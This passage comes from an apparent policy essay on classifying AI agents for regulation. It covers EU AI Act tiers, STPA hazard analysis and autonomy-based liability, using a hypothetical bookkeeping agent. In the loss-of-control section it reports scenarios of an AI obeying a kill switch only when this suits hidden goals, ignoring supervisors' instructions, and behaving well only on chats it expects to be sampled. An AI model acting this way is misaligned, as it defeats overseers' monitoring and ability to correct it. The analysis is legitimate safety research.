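Agents strengthen O'Keefe's side of this. The phishing argument assumes a division of labour in which the model writes the text and a person, who knows the plan, does everything else. An agent can do everything else too. If a criminal told the office agent to write the email, build a fake login page, send out the link and collect the passwords, it would have the whole scheme in front of it and could refuse without giving up email. (A careful criminal could still divide the job among several agents, so that each one saw only an innocent piece.)

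An accident can happen without anyone hiding the context. Suppose a firm's AI agent reads an email that wrongly reports a change to a supplier's bank account. Whether the agent pays or checks first depends on its propensities, which developers can influence through training before any customer has the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion holds in this example, but they argued from the information a model has, and for agents it is better to argue from the systems a model can access. How much the firm loses depends on the agent's payment limit and on whether anyone checks the ledger. The firm would lose nothing if the model were just as easy to deceive but had no access to a payment service.

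Their essay already proposed that red teamers test whether AI agents could automate a whole attack, from scanning social media for information to taking over an account and hiding the traces. This is a test of capability, but they wanted the results to warn defenders early enough to prepare, not to judge the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor have not withdrawn the essay, and still list it among their foundational pieces in *At a glance*, a guide to their newsletter. They and a colleague set out their present position in November 2026, when they announced a research organisation called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour a broad set of defences "of which alignment is only one part". They want resilience, roughly society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, to become central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and very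 capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection that does not depend on aligning every model or keeping it from people who would misuse it. This position gives the model's own properties a clearer place than the 2024 title did, but most of the emphasis is still on the model's surroundings.

### The EU AI Act

The largest attempt to put classification by use into law is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. A research briefing, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The compute threshold belongs to the rules on models. The rules on systems have four tiers:

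| Tier | What puts a system there | Main consequence | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | One of ten listed practices, such as social scoring | Ban | In force |
| High-risk | A safety role in certain products, or a listed use | Checks before sale, documentation, human oversight | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Limited risk | Dealing directly with people, or producing deepfakes | People must know that AI is involved | In force since August 2026, with some transition periods |
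| Minimal risk | Everything else | Almost none | No start date needed |

The Act's most detailed duties, those for the high-risk tier, have been delayed by an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, a few days before they were due to begin. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed use and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The amendment also banned two more practices. Those bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes.

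Other parts of the Act became enforceable on schedule. EUbusiness's *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that the Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August 2026, although a country that has not yet set up its authority can do little to enforce the rules.

A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, if certain EU product laws require an outside body to check that product. Medical devices and machinery are typical examples. The second covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is high-risk under Annex III only if its particular use is on the list.

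On 19 May 2026, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which explain how to apply these rules. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, but they are the best evidence of how regulators will read the Act. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, forecast a final version by the end of 2026.

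For the list of uses, the Commission calls a system's intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether it falls into the high-risk tier. The intended purpose is the use that the provider (usually the developer or seller) describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Having a person approve the system's decisions does not move it out of the tier, because this does not change the system's intended purpose.

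An exemption known as the filter covers systems whose use is on the list but which do not materially influence a decision. It applies in four cases: performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has finished, looking for patterns in past decisions, and preparing material for an assessment. Providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify. Systems that profile people never qualify. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict how well they will do a job.

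### The office agent gets a new task

Suppose a software company sells the office agent for bookkeeping and makes clear in all its materials that customers must not use it for hiring. The agent is not part of a regulated product, and paying a firm's bills is not on the list, so it is not high-risk. If it writes directly to suppliers, it falls in the limited-risk tier, because they have to know that they are dealing with an AI unless that is obvious.

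The firm then advertises a job. Applications arrive in the mailbox that the agent already reads, and the manager asks it to pick the five best. Ranking applicants is a listed use under employment. In a worked example in *Employment*, the Commission classes a tool that produces a "top 5 candidates" list as high-risk, even though recruiters may overrule it. The filter doesn't exempt this use, because the ranking influences who gets the job.

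The agent's class has now changed, although its model, its tools and its permissions are the same as before. The Commission's examples show how small the change in instructions can be:

| What the manager asks for | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the month's bills | Not high-risk | Not a listed use |
| Confirm that each application has arrived | Exempt | No effect on who gets the job |
| Put the CVs into a searchable database | Exempt | A narrow task with no material effect on selection |
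| Arrange the interviews | Exempt | Purely logistical |
| Rank the applicants | High-risk | Influences who gets the job |
| Give the best shifts to the most punctual staff | High-risk | Evaluates workers and affects their pay |

The exempt examples are tools built for one job, and an agent might not be exempt. In one paragraph of the guidelines, the Commission treats linked actions by an agentic system as high-risk if together they serve a high-risk purpose. In another, it appears to deny the filter to any component of an agentic system. If it does, an agent that only arranged interviews could be high-risk. The second paragraph refers back to the wrong place in the document, though, so the apparent denial may be a drafting mistake.

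Unlike the material schemes, the Act's list classifies systems by use alone. The IAEA moves an unattended generator up one category because of its use, but it starts from the activity of the source. Classifying by use makes sense for the harms the legislators had in mind. A biased shortlist can deprive applicants of jobs, and the harm to them is the same whether a powerful model or a crude scoring program produced it.

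The resulting classification is a poor guide to how much damage an agent could do by itself. Raising the office agent's payment limit does not change its class under the Act, though it would raise the agent's score under a scheme based on permissions. A program that can only sort CVs is in a higher tier than an agent that could empty the firm's bank account.

Changing the task may also change who is responsible. The Commission reminds buyers that, under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who modifies a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties. From December 2027, the manager's request could leave a small firm with obligations designed for a software company. It is less clear whether one typed instruction counts as modifying a purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

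### Agents without a single purpose

The bookkeeping agent was easy to classify because its seller named a purpose. But many companies sell agents as general assistants, and the provider has to classify these agents before they go on the market, when the provider cannot know what each customer will ask for.

If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising contradicts the exclusion. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that the standard may be hard to meet, since many providers promote their products for recruitment and legal research.

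This closes an obvious loophole, but it also makes the class depend partly on how the seller markets the software. A general-purpose assistant becomes high-risk even for a customer who uses it only to pay bills, while a seller can keep the same software out of the tier by marketing it carefully. Chemists would not accept this for a solvent, although the GHS does something similar when it treats a mixture with unknown ingredients as more toxic.

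Agents also choose their own intermediate steps. Suppose the manager asks the bookkeeping agent to clear the mailbox backlog, forgetting that it contains 200 job applications. The agent reads them, decides that most are weak and sends rejections. It has selected job applicants, which is a high-risk use, but neither the seller nor the manager intended it to. Calling this misuse seems wrong, since the manager made an ordinary request. Even if it were misuse, that would not settle the system's class, because the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes in *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) that foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of a system's intended purpose.

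Defenders of use-based law have a good reply to much of this. Law often deals with general-purpose things by regulating what people do with them, and the Act can cover agents in several ways. The presumption about broad marketing covers general assistants. Article 25 can apply to a firm that turns a bookkeeping agent into a recruiting agent. If a provider divides a hiring agent into harmless-looking modules, the Commission would still classify the combination as one system. The rules on general-purpose models apply regardless of the purpose of any agent built on those models.

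Some of these tools work because they reintroduce the system's own properties into the classification. To decide which uses of a general assistant are foreseeable, a regulator must assess what it can do. A more capable agent has more foreseeable uses, so it is more likely to be classed as high-risk unless the seller rules those uses out. This is a sensible way to handle a product with no fixed purpose, but it means the class no longer depends on use alone.

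The mailbox case is harder to fit into a use-based classification. If the seller really excluded hiring, the agent probably stays outside the high-risk tier, and the duties that might have prevented the rejections do not apply. Discrimination and data protection law still protect the rejected applicants, because they apply to the employer whatever class the software is in. But those laws would mostly help the applicants afterwards, and only if they found out what had happened.

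The Commission must review the list of uses every year and can also add to it without a full amendment of the Act, but only within the eight existing areas. Bookkeeping is not one of them, so making the office agent high-risk because of the payments it can send would take new legislation.

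## The case that harm arises from the causal chain

When the office agent rejected job applicants while clearing the mailbox, the manager's request was only part of the cause. The agent could also send mail without approval, and nobody checked the rejections before they went out. Many safety engineers would therefore analyse the whole sequence of events and the controls that could have interrupted it. They would consider a label on any single component insufficient.

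### Two meanings of "hazard"

Chemists consider chlorine a hazard even in a sealed tank, but for many safety engineers the hazard is chlorine escaping from the plant. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in a worst-case environment. A loss is anything the people concerned find unacceptable, such as a death or a leaked secret.

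One of their examples is a nuclear power plant that releases radioactive material. Whether anyone dies depends partly on the wind and on how close the nearest city is, and the plant's engineers may control neither. They can control the release, so the release is the hazard. Even if the wind happens to blow the material out to sea and nobody is harmed, the plant was still in a hazardous state.

A hazard must also be a state that the system should never be in. An aircraft in flight might crash, but flying is its purpose, so the hazard is flying too close to another aircraft. Similarly, a ledger that lacks a record the firm still needs is a hazard in this sense, but the office agent's ability to delete records is not, because the firm wants it to delete duplicates.

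The international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 falls between the two usages. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that the standard defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and uses a separate term, "hazardous event", for an event that can cause harm. The paper adds that it is still unclear which hazardous events developers should list for the most advanced AI models. People who agree on all the facts can therefore disagree about whether a model "is a hazard", much as they could date the hazard in Goiânia from the making of the capsule or from the day the clinic left it behind.

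### Accidents as failures of control

Older methods of safety analysis treat an accident as a chain of events. For example, moisture gets into a steel tank, the metal corrodes, the tank bursts under pressure, and the fragments injure someone. Engineers try to break the chain with barriers or stronger parts, and they estimate the danger by combining the probabilities of the events.

Testing parts separately works less well when every part does what its designers intended. Leveson and Thomas describe how drivers in Washington State were unable to get their rental cars off the ferries. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The ferries' motion triggered the device, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. An inspector testing the device in a car park would have found nothing wrong with it.

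Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* proposes an alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which accidents happen when controls fail to keep a process within safety constraints. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on the process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses its actions using a *process model*, its representation of the process's current state.

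The Mars Polar Lander shows how a wrong process model can cause a loss. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the craft touched the ground. The sensors on the landing legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals but had not included them in the software's requirements. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

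Control loops can also be layered. For example, a regulator constrains a company, the company constrains its manager, the manager supervises an agent and the agent edits a ledger. "Causal chain" is therefore loose shorthand for this view. Leveson and Thomas offer STAMP as an alternative to chains of failures, although they count a simple chain as a special case.

### Working through a wrong deletion

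STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the four-step method for applying STAMP before an accident happens. Suppose the manager asks the office agent to remove duplicates from the supplier register, and the agent deletes records that the firm still needs.

The analyst begins with losses and hazards. The firm does not want to lose the payment history it needs for disputes and audits, and its suppliers do not want to go unpaid. The hazard is that the register lacks a record the firm still needs and nobody can restore it. A mistake by the agent is only one possible cause, and listing it as the hazard would distract the analyst from the others. Inverting the hazard gives the safety constraint that every record the firm still needs must be in the register or recoverable. A further constraint, for when the first fails, requires somebody to notice a wrong deletion in time to reverse it.

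The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they get. The manager instructs the agent and can suspend it. The agent searches, merges and deletes records. An administrator sets the agent's permissions and keeps backups for, say, 30 days. The register returns search results to the agent, which sends the manager a summary of its work. The diagram already shows a weakness, since everything the manager knows about the register comes from the agent.

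The third step is to find unsafe control actions. Thomas (2020), in slides for an introduction to STPA, sets out the standard headings, which are the rows here:

| How the action could be unsafe | The agent deletes a record | The manager suspends the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | No record goes missing, but a duplicate may lead to a double payment | The manager leaves the agent running while it deletes needed records |
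| Provided | The agent deletes a record the firm still needs | The agent has deleted two entries but not yet saved the merged one |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent deletes an entry before copying its payment history | The manager acts after the backups have expired |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent carries on past the duplicates into older records | The manager lifts the suspension before anyone finds the cause |

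Suspending the agent is the obvious emergency measure, and the table shows that it can cause the hazard too.

Finally, the analyst writes scenarios that explain how these things could happen. For example, two branches of one supplier might share a name but have different tax numbers and bank accounts. If the search results show only names and cities, the agent may conclude that the branches are duplicates and delete one. The agent's reasoning is sensible given what it saw, the database carries out a valid command, and the agent has permission to delete the record.

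Scenarios also include correct commands that have no effect. For example, the manager might suspend the agent, but the database might still carry out the deletions already in its queue. The backups may not help either. If the deleted branch bills once a quarter, the firm may not notice the gap for about 90 days, and by then the last backup will have been gone for 60 days.

On this analysis, the firm could add tax numbers to the search results, send the manager a log directly from the register, or keep backups for 120 days instead of 30, all without changing the model. A developer could also train the model to ask about doubtful duplicates, so its propensities matter too. But with the same model, permissions and purpose, a firm that keeps backups for 30 days loses the quarterly supplier's record permanently, while one that keeps them for 120 days can restore it in an afternoon. Neither a capability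 threshold nor the EU's tiers would distinguish the two firms.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts these steps to an agent that resolves calendar clashes. In the example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. The researchers derive two rules from their analysis. The agent must leave out of an email any information that is private to someone other than the recipient, and it must notify every attendee after changing an event. They want software outside the agent to enforce such rules, so that safety does not depend on the agent choosing to follow them.

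Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model of the agent's tools, using a program that checks every sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks of private data without the rules but found none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. In a real office, the guarantee would depend on someone labelling private information correctly. They chose a narrow agent because they think it is hard to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one.

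### A reusable table of causes

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) compiled a table of ways people might lose control of a system containing AI, so that analysts would not have to start each analysis from scratch. They began with a simple control loop in which people supervise such a system while it operates. They then considered how an advanced AI could cause problems at each part of the loop: the supervisors' rules for acting, their process model, the system itself, and the channels for commands and feedback.

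Each row of the table connects a hazard and a control action to a type of failure, its cause and the characteristic of AI behind it. In one row, the control action is a kill switch. The AI has goals that its supervisors don't know about, and it obeys commands only when they don't interfere with those goals. The supervisors' process model is wrong, and the characteristics behind the failure are misaligned objectives, agency and situational awareness (the AI's understanding of its own circumstances). An analyst examining a particular system can read the table from effect to cause. Regulators may prefer to read it from cause to effect, to see what a given characteristic could lead to.

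The characteristics in the table overlap with Property X, Matteucci and colleagues' term for whatever makes an AI system dangerous in itself. But the table also lists causes such as human error, slow regulation and an organisation's dependence on a valuable system. An analyst can therefore take a dangerous property seriously without expecting it to determine the outcome.

To demonstrate the table, Barrett and colleagues describe a fictional intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chats and flags bomb plots to a human officer. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a plot that nobody has identified. Supervisors check samples of flagged and unflagged chats, compare them with other intelligence and adjust the agent.

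In one scenario, the supervisors tell the agent to flag every chat containing a certain term. The agent learns that this would overwhelm the officers with false alarms, and ignores the instruction. The supervisors force the change through, which makes the officers more likely to miss a real plot. In a less sympathetic scenario, the agent predicts which chats the supervisors will sample and behaves well only on those.

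The demonstration shows that people can use the table to produce specific, plausible scenarios, including one that an analyst might not think of unprompted, in which the agent disobeys for a good reason. However, the researchers applied their own table to a case they had made up and did not compare it with another method, so the exercise cannot show that the table finds more than brainstorming would. It also does not show how likely the scenarios are. Barrett and colleagues call the table preliminary and say that no method of hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list.

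A better test would have analysts study a system without knowing that it had already had an accident. Leveson and Thomas report that in some comparisons of this kind, only STPA uncovered the cause. They developed STPA, so they are not neutral judges, but somebody could run the same kind of test on AI incidents.

The table also covers only one of the office agent's roles. It places the AI in the system being supervised, which fits the manager's control of the agent. But in the wrong deletion, the agent was itself the controller of the register. Barrett and colleagues leave automated controllers for later work.

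### From hazard to harm

Risk pathway modelling is a simpler approach, in which the analyst maps the steps from a hazard to a harm without drawing all the control loops. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, applies it to six large-scale risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and sudden or gradual loss of control. Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions:

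| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate or accidental harm | Unintentional |
| Competency | AI succeeding at something harmful, or failing at something useful | Variable, or competent |
| Entity | Harm from people, AI or both | Variable |
| Polarity | One agent or several | Several |
| Linearity | A direct path, or feedback and cascades | Non-linear |
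| Reach | Harm mainly to those involved, or to outsiders | Those involved |
| Order | A direct effect, or a consequence of another effect | Variable, or direct |

The double entries show where Chin's discussion of this risk differs from the summary table. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective. Still, if one author can rate the same risk two ways, several regulators would probably disagree more often.

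The pathway to gradual loss of control starts when companies widely adopt AI systems because they are good at many kinds of work. The systems displace human workers, who lose their incomes and can no longer afford basic necessities, and people end up with less control over their lives. Intervention is possible at each step. Restricting the AI at the start would be difficult because people want what it can do, so Chin expects most of the work to come later, in managing how AI enters the economy and making sure people's needs are met. With a biological design tool, by contrast, developers could limit the dangerous capability itself.

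A pathway can help a regulator decide when to focus on the model and when to focus on its surroundings. It does not provide a common scale, because the hazard in Chin's pathways is usually a model's capability, but for environmental harm it is an energy-intensive data centre, and for war it is an unstable international situation. The pathways also don't include probabilities, and each covers only one of the ways a risk could unfold.

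### Whether anyone can list the risks in advance

Paz (2025) goes further in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, arguing that companies, users and regulators keep adapting to one another, so a new rule changes the behaviour it was meant to control. Risk tiers work only if someone can list the harms beforehand and the causes stay much the same once the rules are in force. Paz thinks neither condition holds for AI in society. Finer categories and better data would not help, because the problem is "not primarily epistemic". The risk arises from how these groups interact, so a regulator cannot find it by measuring the system alone.

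Paz's main illustration is a regulator that puts hiring software in a high-risk tier. Employers respond by splitting the software into parts that each fall below the threshold for strict rules. One program filters applications, another makes recommendations and a person signs off. Every part passes its audit and the regulator's figures show excellent compliance, but the parts together still discriminate. Small firms that can't afford the paperwork also leave the market.

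The story is plausible, but Paz invented it and offers no data on how often such things happen. The European Commission has also listed this risk in advance, in draft guidelines that count a hiring system made up of several modules as one system. Employers may well find another way around the rule, and the regulator will then have to revise its list. Paz is right that such lists go out of date, partly because people respond to them, but regulators can correct them.

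Safety researchers had a similar argument decades ago. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and are tightly linked. He thought nobody should build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) agree in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that engineers usually cannot predict every accident in a complex system. But engineers can still prevent whole classes of accidents and limit the damage from causes they did not foresee, as shipbuilders do by providing lifeboats.

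Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, or adding spare and protective parts. Added parts can cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But designers can also remove hazards, simplify a system or loosen the links between its parts. For example, air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake.

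For the office agent, this is a convincing answer to Paz. Long-lived backups protect the firm against wrong deletions, whatever their cause. Similarly, a developer can isolate a test environment without having foreseen the Hugging Face break-in. A one-day delay on large payments would make a bad decision less likely to empty the firm's bank account.

The answer is weaker for slow changes across a whole society. In gradual loss of control, there may be no moment when everyone agrees that a disaster is under way, and people may already depend on the systems they would need to restrict. Leveson and Thomas distinguish the system theory behind STAMP from the complexity theory that Paz draws on, and consider system theory sufficient for engineering, including the design of organisations. A bookkeeping agent's controls are much closer to an engineered system than a national labour market is.

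### Who would do all this analysis

The practical objection, that no regulator could carry out a full analysis of every deployment, is harder to answer. Thomas (2024) describes STPA training as about 40 hours of hands-on instruction, after which participants must meet 25 criteria to earn a certificate. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, call such methods labour-intensive and see cost as the main constraint on STPA. Leveson and Thomas say STPA costs much less than older methods. Both may be right, since a method can save an aircraft manufacturer money and still cost too much for a small firm with a bookkeeping agent.

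AI can do some of the analysis. Tetteh and colleagues ran an AI tool with models from five vendors, and it listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. If 1,000 firms each submitted an analysis of that size, a regulator would receive between 45,000 and 183,000 unsafe control actions, in addition to the scenarios. Somebody would have to check them, because tools of this kind can cite safety standards that do not exist or write requirements too vague to test.

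The results also depend on which model does the analysis, far more than toxicity results for a solvent should depend on which laboratory tests it. When Tetteh and colleagues had their tool analyse its own design, a pair of strong models recovered all eight of the principles the team had set for governing such tools, and a weaker pair recovered three.

Chemical regulators avoid a similar bottleneck by dividing the work, and AI regulators might be able to do the same. The agent's seller could supply a general analysis, and each firm using the agent could add what only it knows, such as how long it keeps backups. Barrett and colleagues suggest that safety practitioners could develop and share tables of causes, which would save some effort. The regulator would then check a sample and concentrate on the deployments that could do the most damage.

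Safety engineers do use levels, but they tend to assign them after the analysis. Feakins and colleagues give the example of safety integrity levels, which engineers set by assessing the risk and then working out how much they have to reduce it. Because such a level summarises a completed analysis, a regulator cannot use it to decide which of several thousand agents to analyse. For that, the regulator needs something much quicker to check, even if it is crude.

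## Proposals to grade agents by autonomy

Several groups of researchers would keep classes but base them on how independently an agent acts, rather than on what it could do in principle or which task it has. For example, an office agent might wait for approval before paying a bill, or it might pay first and report afterwards. A regulator could find out which it does in a few minutes.

Engineers have graded machines by autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. The best-known descendant is J3016, the driving automation scale from the engineering association SAE International.

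### Five levels and a self-driving car

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a brief by the European think tank Interface and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, sorts AI agents into five levels of autonomy. The brief is mainly about who should pay when an agent causes harm. The levels depend on how broad the agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and how far it can reach, from a closed system to the open web.

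| Level | The agent | Who mainly answers for harm | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Does a few narrow tasks under close oversight | User | Unlikely |
| 3 | Does more, with the user still in charge | User, or beginning to shift | Unlikely |
| 4 | Pursues broad goals, perhaps with checks such as approval of payments | Shifting to the developer | Depends on how well the checks work |
| 5 | Has very open access and little human oversight | Mostly the developer | Possible |

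Strict liability means having to pay for harm even after taking every reasonable precaution. "Developer" covers everyone who built the agent, from the base model to the software around it, so a victim would not have to work out which of them made the mistake. Level 3 has two entries because the brief is inconsistent. In its summary, responsibility starts to shift at that level, but in the main text it stays with users until level 4.

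The principle that liability follows control comes from British law on self-driving cars. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who sits in the vehicle while an authorised self-driving feature is on, and who is able to take control but is not doing so. If the car runs a red light, that person commits no offence, and the company behind the self-driving system is responsible. If the car signals that the person must take over, the immunity normally ends after a transition period. The user-in-charge remains responsible for other things, such as unpaid tolls. An Act from 2018 covers compensation. Interface explains that the insurer pays the victim promptly and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault.

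When Interface applies the Act to agents, it says users are liable when they are "in charge" of the vehicle, but under the Act the user-in-charge has immunity. The principle still holds despite this error, since the immunity exists because the person is not driving.

Cars and agents differ in more serious ways. The immunity applies only in a vehicle that the authorities have approved for self-driving, and the same car may qualify in some circumstances but not others. Agents have no such approval, so Interface expects users to take more care in choosing one. The British scheme is also untested. A note by the law firm SHMA, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, describes its provisions as not yet in force.

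If applied uncritically, the principle would also reward carelessness, because a manager who let the office agent act freely would have less control and therefore less liability. For this reason, Interface proposes that users keep some responsibility, including a duty to decide carefully whether to deploy an agent at all. It hopes developers will add more approval steps and emergency overrides to keep their products out of level 5.

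### Autonomy as a moving quantity

An autonomy level assigned when an agent is bought may not describe how people use it a year later. *Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) therefore proposes tracking three quantities over time. *Decision authority* is who actually makes the decision. *Process autonomy* is how far the system runs without human intervention or supervision. *Accountability* is how responsibility is divided, including how people can challenge a decision or get redress.

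An agent's process autonomy and decision authority can change independently. A program that scans transactions all night has high process autonomy, but if it only flags suspicious ones for a person to review, it has little decision authority. If the bank lets it decline them automatically, its authority rises and it needs stronger safeguards, even though it scans the same way as before.

Engin and Hand want to keep categories, which they call "essential for decision-making". Their model is body mass index, which varies continuously, but doctors use cut-offs of 25 and 30 to define "overweight" and "obese" and decide what to do. Lenders similarly score borrowers on a continuous scale and move the cut-off for a loan as the economy changes. The GHS forbids countries to move its limits in this way. Engin and Hand also warn that thresholds that move too often would react to noise and confuse everyone.

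They give four examples of thresholds that should trigger a change in oversight:

| Threshold | What has happened | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Verification to delegation | People can no longer check every output | Audit samples and handle exceptions better |
| Process to outcome | Seeing how the system works is no longer enough | Check the results |
| Information to authority | Recommendations have become decisions | Strengthen overrides and settle who is accountable |
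| Individual to collective | Several systems produce joint behaviour | Monitor the whole network |

### The manager stops checking

Suppose the office agent prepares 200 payments a month and cannot send any until the manager clicks "approve". The manager checks the payments carefully at first, but less carefully once busy.

| Month | What the manager does | Decision authority | Process autonomy | Accountability |
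|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Opens all 200 invoices and corrects 8 | Manager | Waits for approval | Manager |
| June | Opens 20 and corrects 1 | Mostly the agent | Waits for approval | Manager |
| December | Approves all 200 unread | The agent | Waits for approval | Manager, on paper |
| Next January | Turns the approval step off | The agent | Pays by itself | Unclear |

Decision authority shifts from the manager to the agent throughout the first year, while process autonomy does not change. A grade based on the approval step would stay the same until the manager turned that step off, and by then the agent would already have been deciding every payment for a month. The firm also still holds the manager formally accountable for decisions the manager no longer makes, which is a problem in itself.

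Engin and Hand suggest that hospitals audit how often doctors override a diagnostic system. The office equivalent is the share of payments that the manager corrects, which falls from 4% in January to 0.5% in June and zero in December. This share would also fall if the agent had become more accurate, but in June the manager found one error among the 20 invoices opened, or 5%, so there is no sign of improvement. If the true error rate is still 4%, about seven of the 180 unopened invoices were wrong, and the firm paid them. The firm could test the manager directly by adding a few false invoices and checking whether the manager notices them.

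Similar drift has happened in real credit scoring. Engin and Hand cite research on lenders that introduced algorithms to support human reviewers, who increasingly deferred to them. They would keep the EU's risk tiers as a baseline and adjust oversight within them. That wouldn't help much in the office example, since paying bills is not a high-risk use and nobody would have to collect the figures. Engin and Hand also acknowledge that there is no standard way yet to measure a system's position on any of the three dimensions, whereas body mass index works partly because people agree on how to take the measurements.

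### Classifying by kind of entity

Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, think regulators should first settle what kind of entity they are dealing with. They score robots and agents as minimal, moderate or deep on four dimensions: computing, physical presence, social relationships and thinking. The pattern of scores leads to one of three tiers:

- **Confined Actors**, such as factory robots and diagnostic software, would come under stricter product liability.
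- **Socially-Aware Interactors**, such as companion robots and AI tutors, would bring duties of care towards the people who come to depend on them.
- **CPST-Integrated Agents**, deeply involved in all four dimensions, would have a limited legal personality, somewhat like a company's. (CPST stands for cyber-physical-social-thinking.) The examples are mostly hypothetical.

An entity can change tier without any technical change, as when a cleaning robot becomes an elderly person's main companion. Ning and Ding would reassess entities after major software updates, after a set period such as 12 months, or when people report a change in the relationship. Independent auditors would check the scores, because manufacturers would gain from understating them.

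This scheme suits companion systems better than systems that do bookkeeping. It gives social relationships the most weight, so a system can score highly on computing and thinking and still be a Confined Actor, the lowest tier. The office agent would probably be in that tier whether it could spend only 500 euros or everything in the account. Ning and Ding accept that systems such as trading algorithms may need different definitions, and that nobody has validated their combined scores.

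The middle tier also includes protection against "arbitrary deactivation", intended to spare people the loss of a companion. If daily dealings with suppliers moved the office agent into that tier, somebody would have to make sure the manager could still suspend it immediately.

### What a grade would do in court

Grades could also determine whether an injured person's case reaches a jury. In American negligence law, the injured person has to show, among other things, that the defendant owed a duty of care. A judge decides whether there was a duty, and in most states this depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable. If the judge finds a duty, a jury usually decides whether the defendant was careless and whether the harm was too remote from the carelessness.

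*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) considers a hospital that lets an AI agent schedule operations. The agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer argues that the error came from an interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data that no reasonable developer could have predicted. This may well be true, and in states such as New York, where courts examine duty closely case by case, the argument could end the lawsuit before a jury hears it.

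Abungu proposes asking about the category of harm instead of the exact path to it. A developer would owe a duty if its autonomous agent caused personal injury through misuse, misalignment or malfunction. The heart patient's family would meet that test without showing that anyone could have predicted the scheduling error. They could still lose if the developer persuaded the jury that it had taken reasonable care or that the harm was too remote.

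The grade determines which agents this rule covers. Abungu uses a scale from 0 to 4 by the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell and colleagues:

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information without affecting what the program does next |
| 1 | Chooses between fixed paths |
| 2 | Chooses which tools to use |
| 3 | Plans and carries out many steps towards a goal that a person has set |
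| 4 | Writes and runs its own code without human prompting |

The relaxed rule would apply at levels 3 and 4. At lower levels, the plaintiff would have to meet the ordinary test, so a developer being sued would have good reason to argue that its product was only level 2.

Abungu justifies the rule by what he calls abstraction choices, the decisions engineers always make about which parts of a problem to specify and which to leave out. AI developers choose huge neural networks, and training methods that reward results, because these perform better, but they lose some ability to explain or predict what the system will do. Abungu thinks developers should not be able to use that unpredictability as a defence.

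One objection is that the opacity comes from the technology itself. Abungu replies that developers chose the technology and could have used something more transparent, such as a simple decision tree. This reply is not convincing for the office agent, because no simple decision tree could read a firm's mail and pay its bills. The realistic alternative would be to not sell such an agent. A better argument is that whoever profits from an unpredictable product should bear more of the cost of its unexpected behavior, whether or not a transparent substitute exists.

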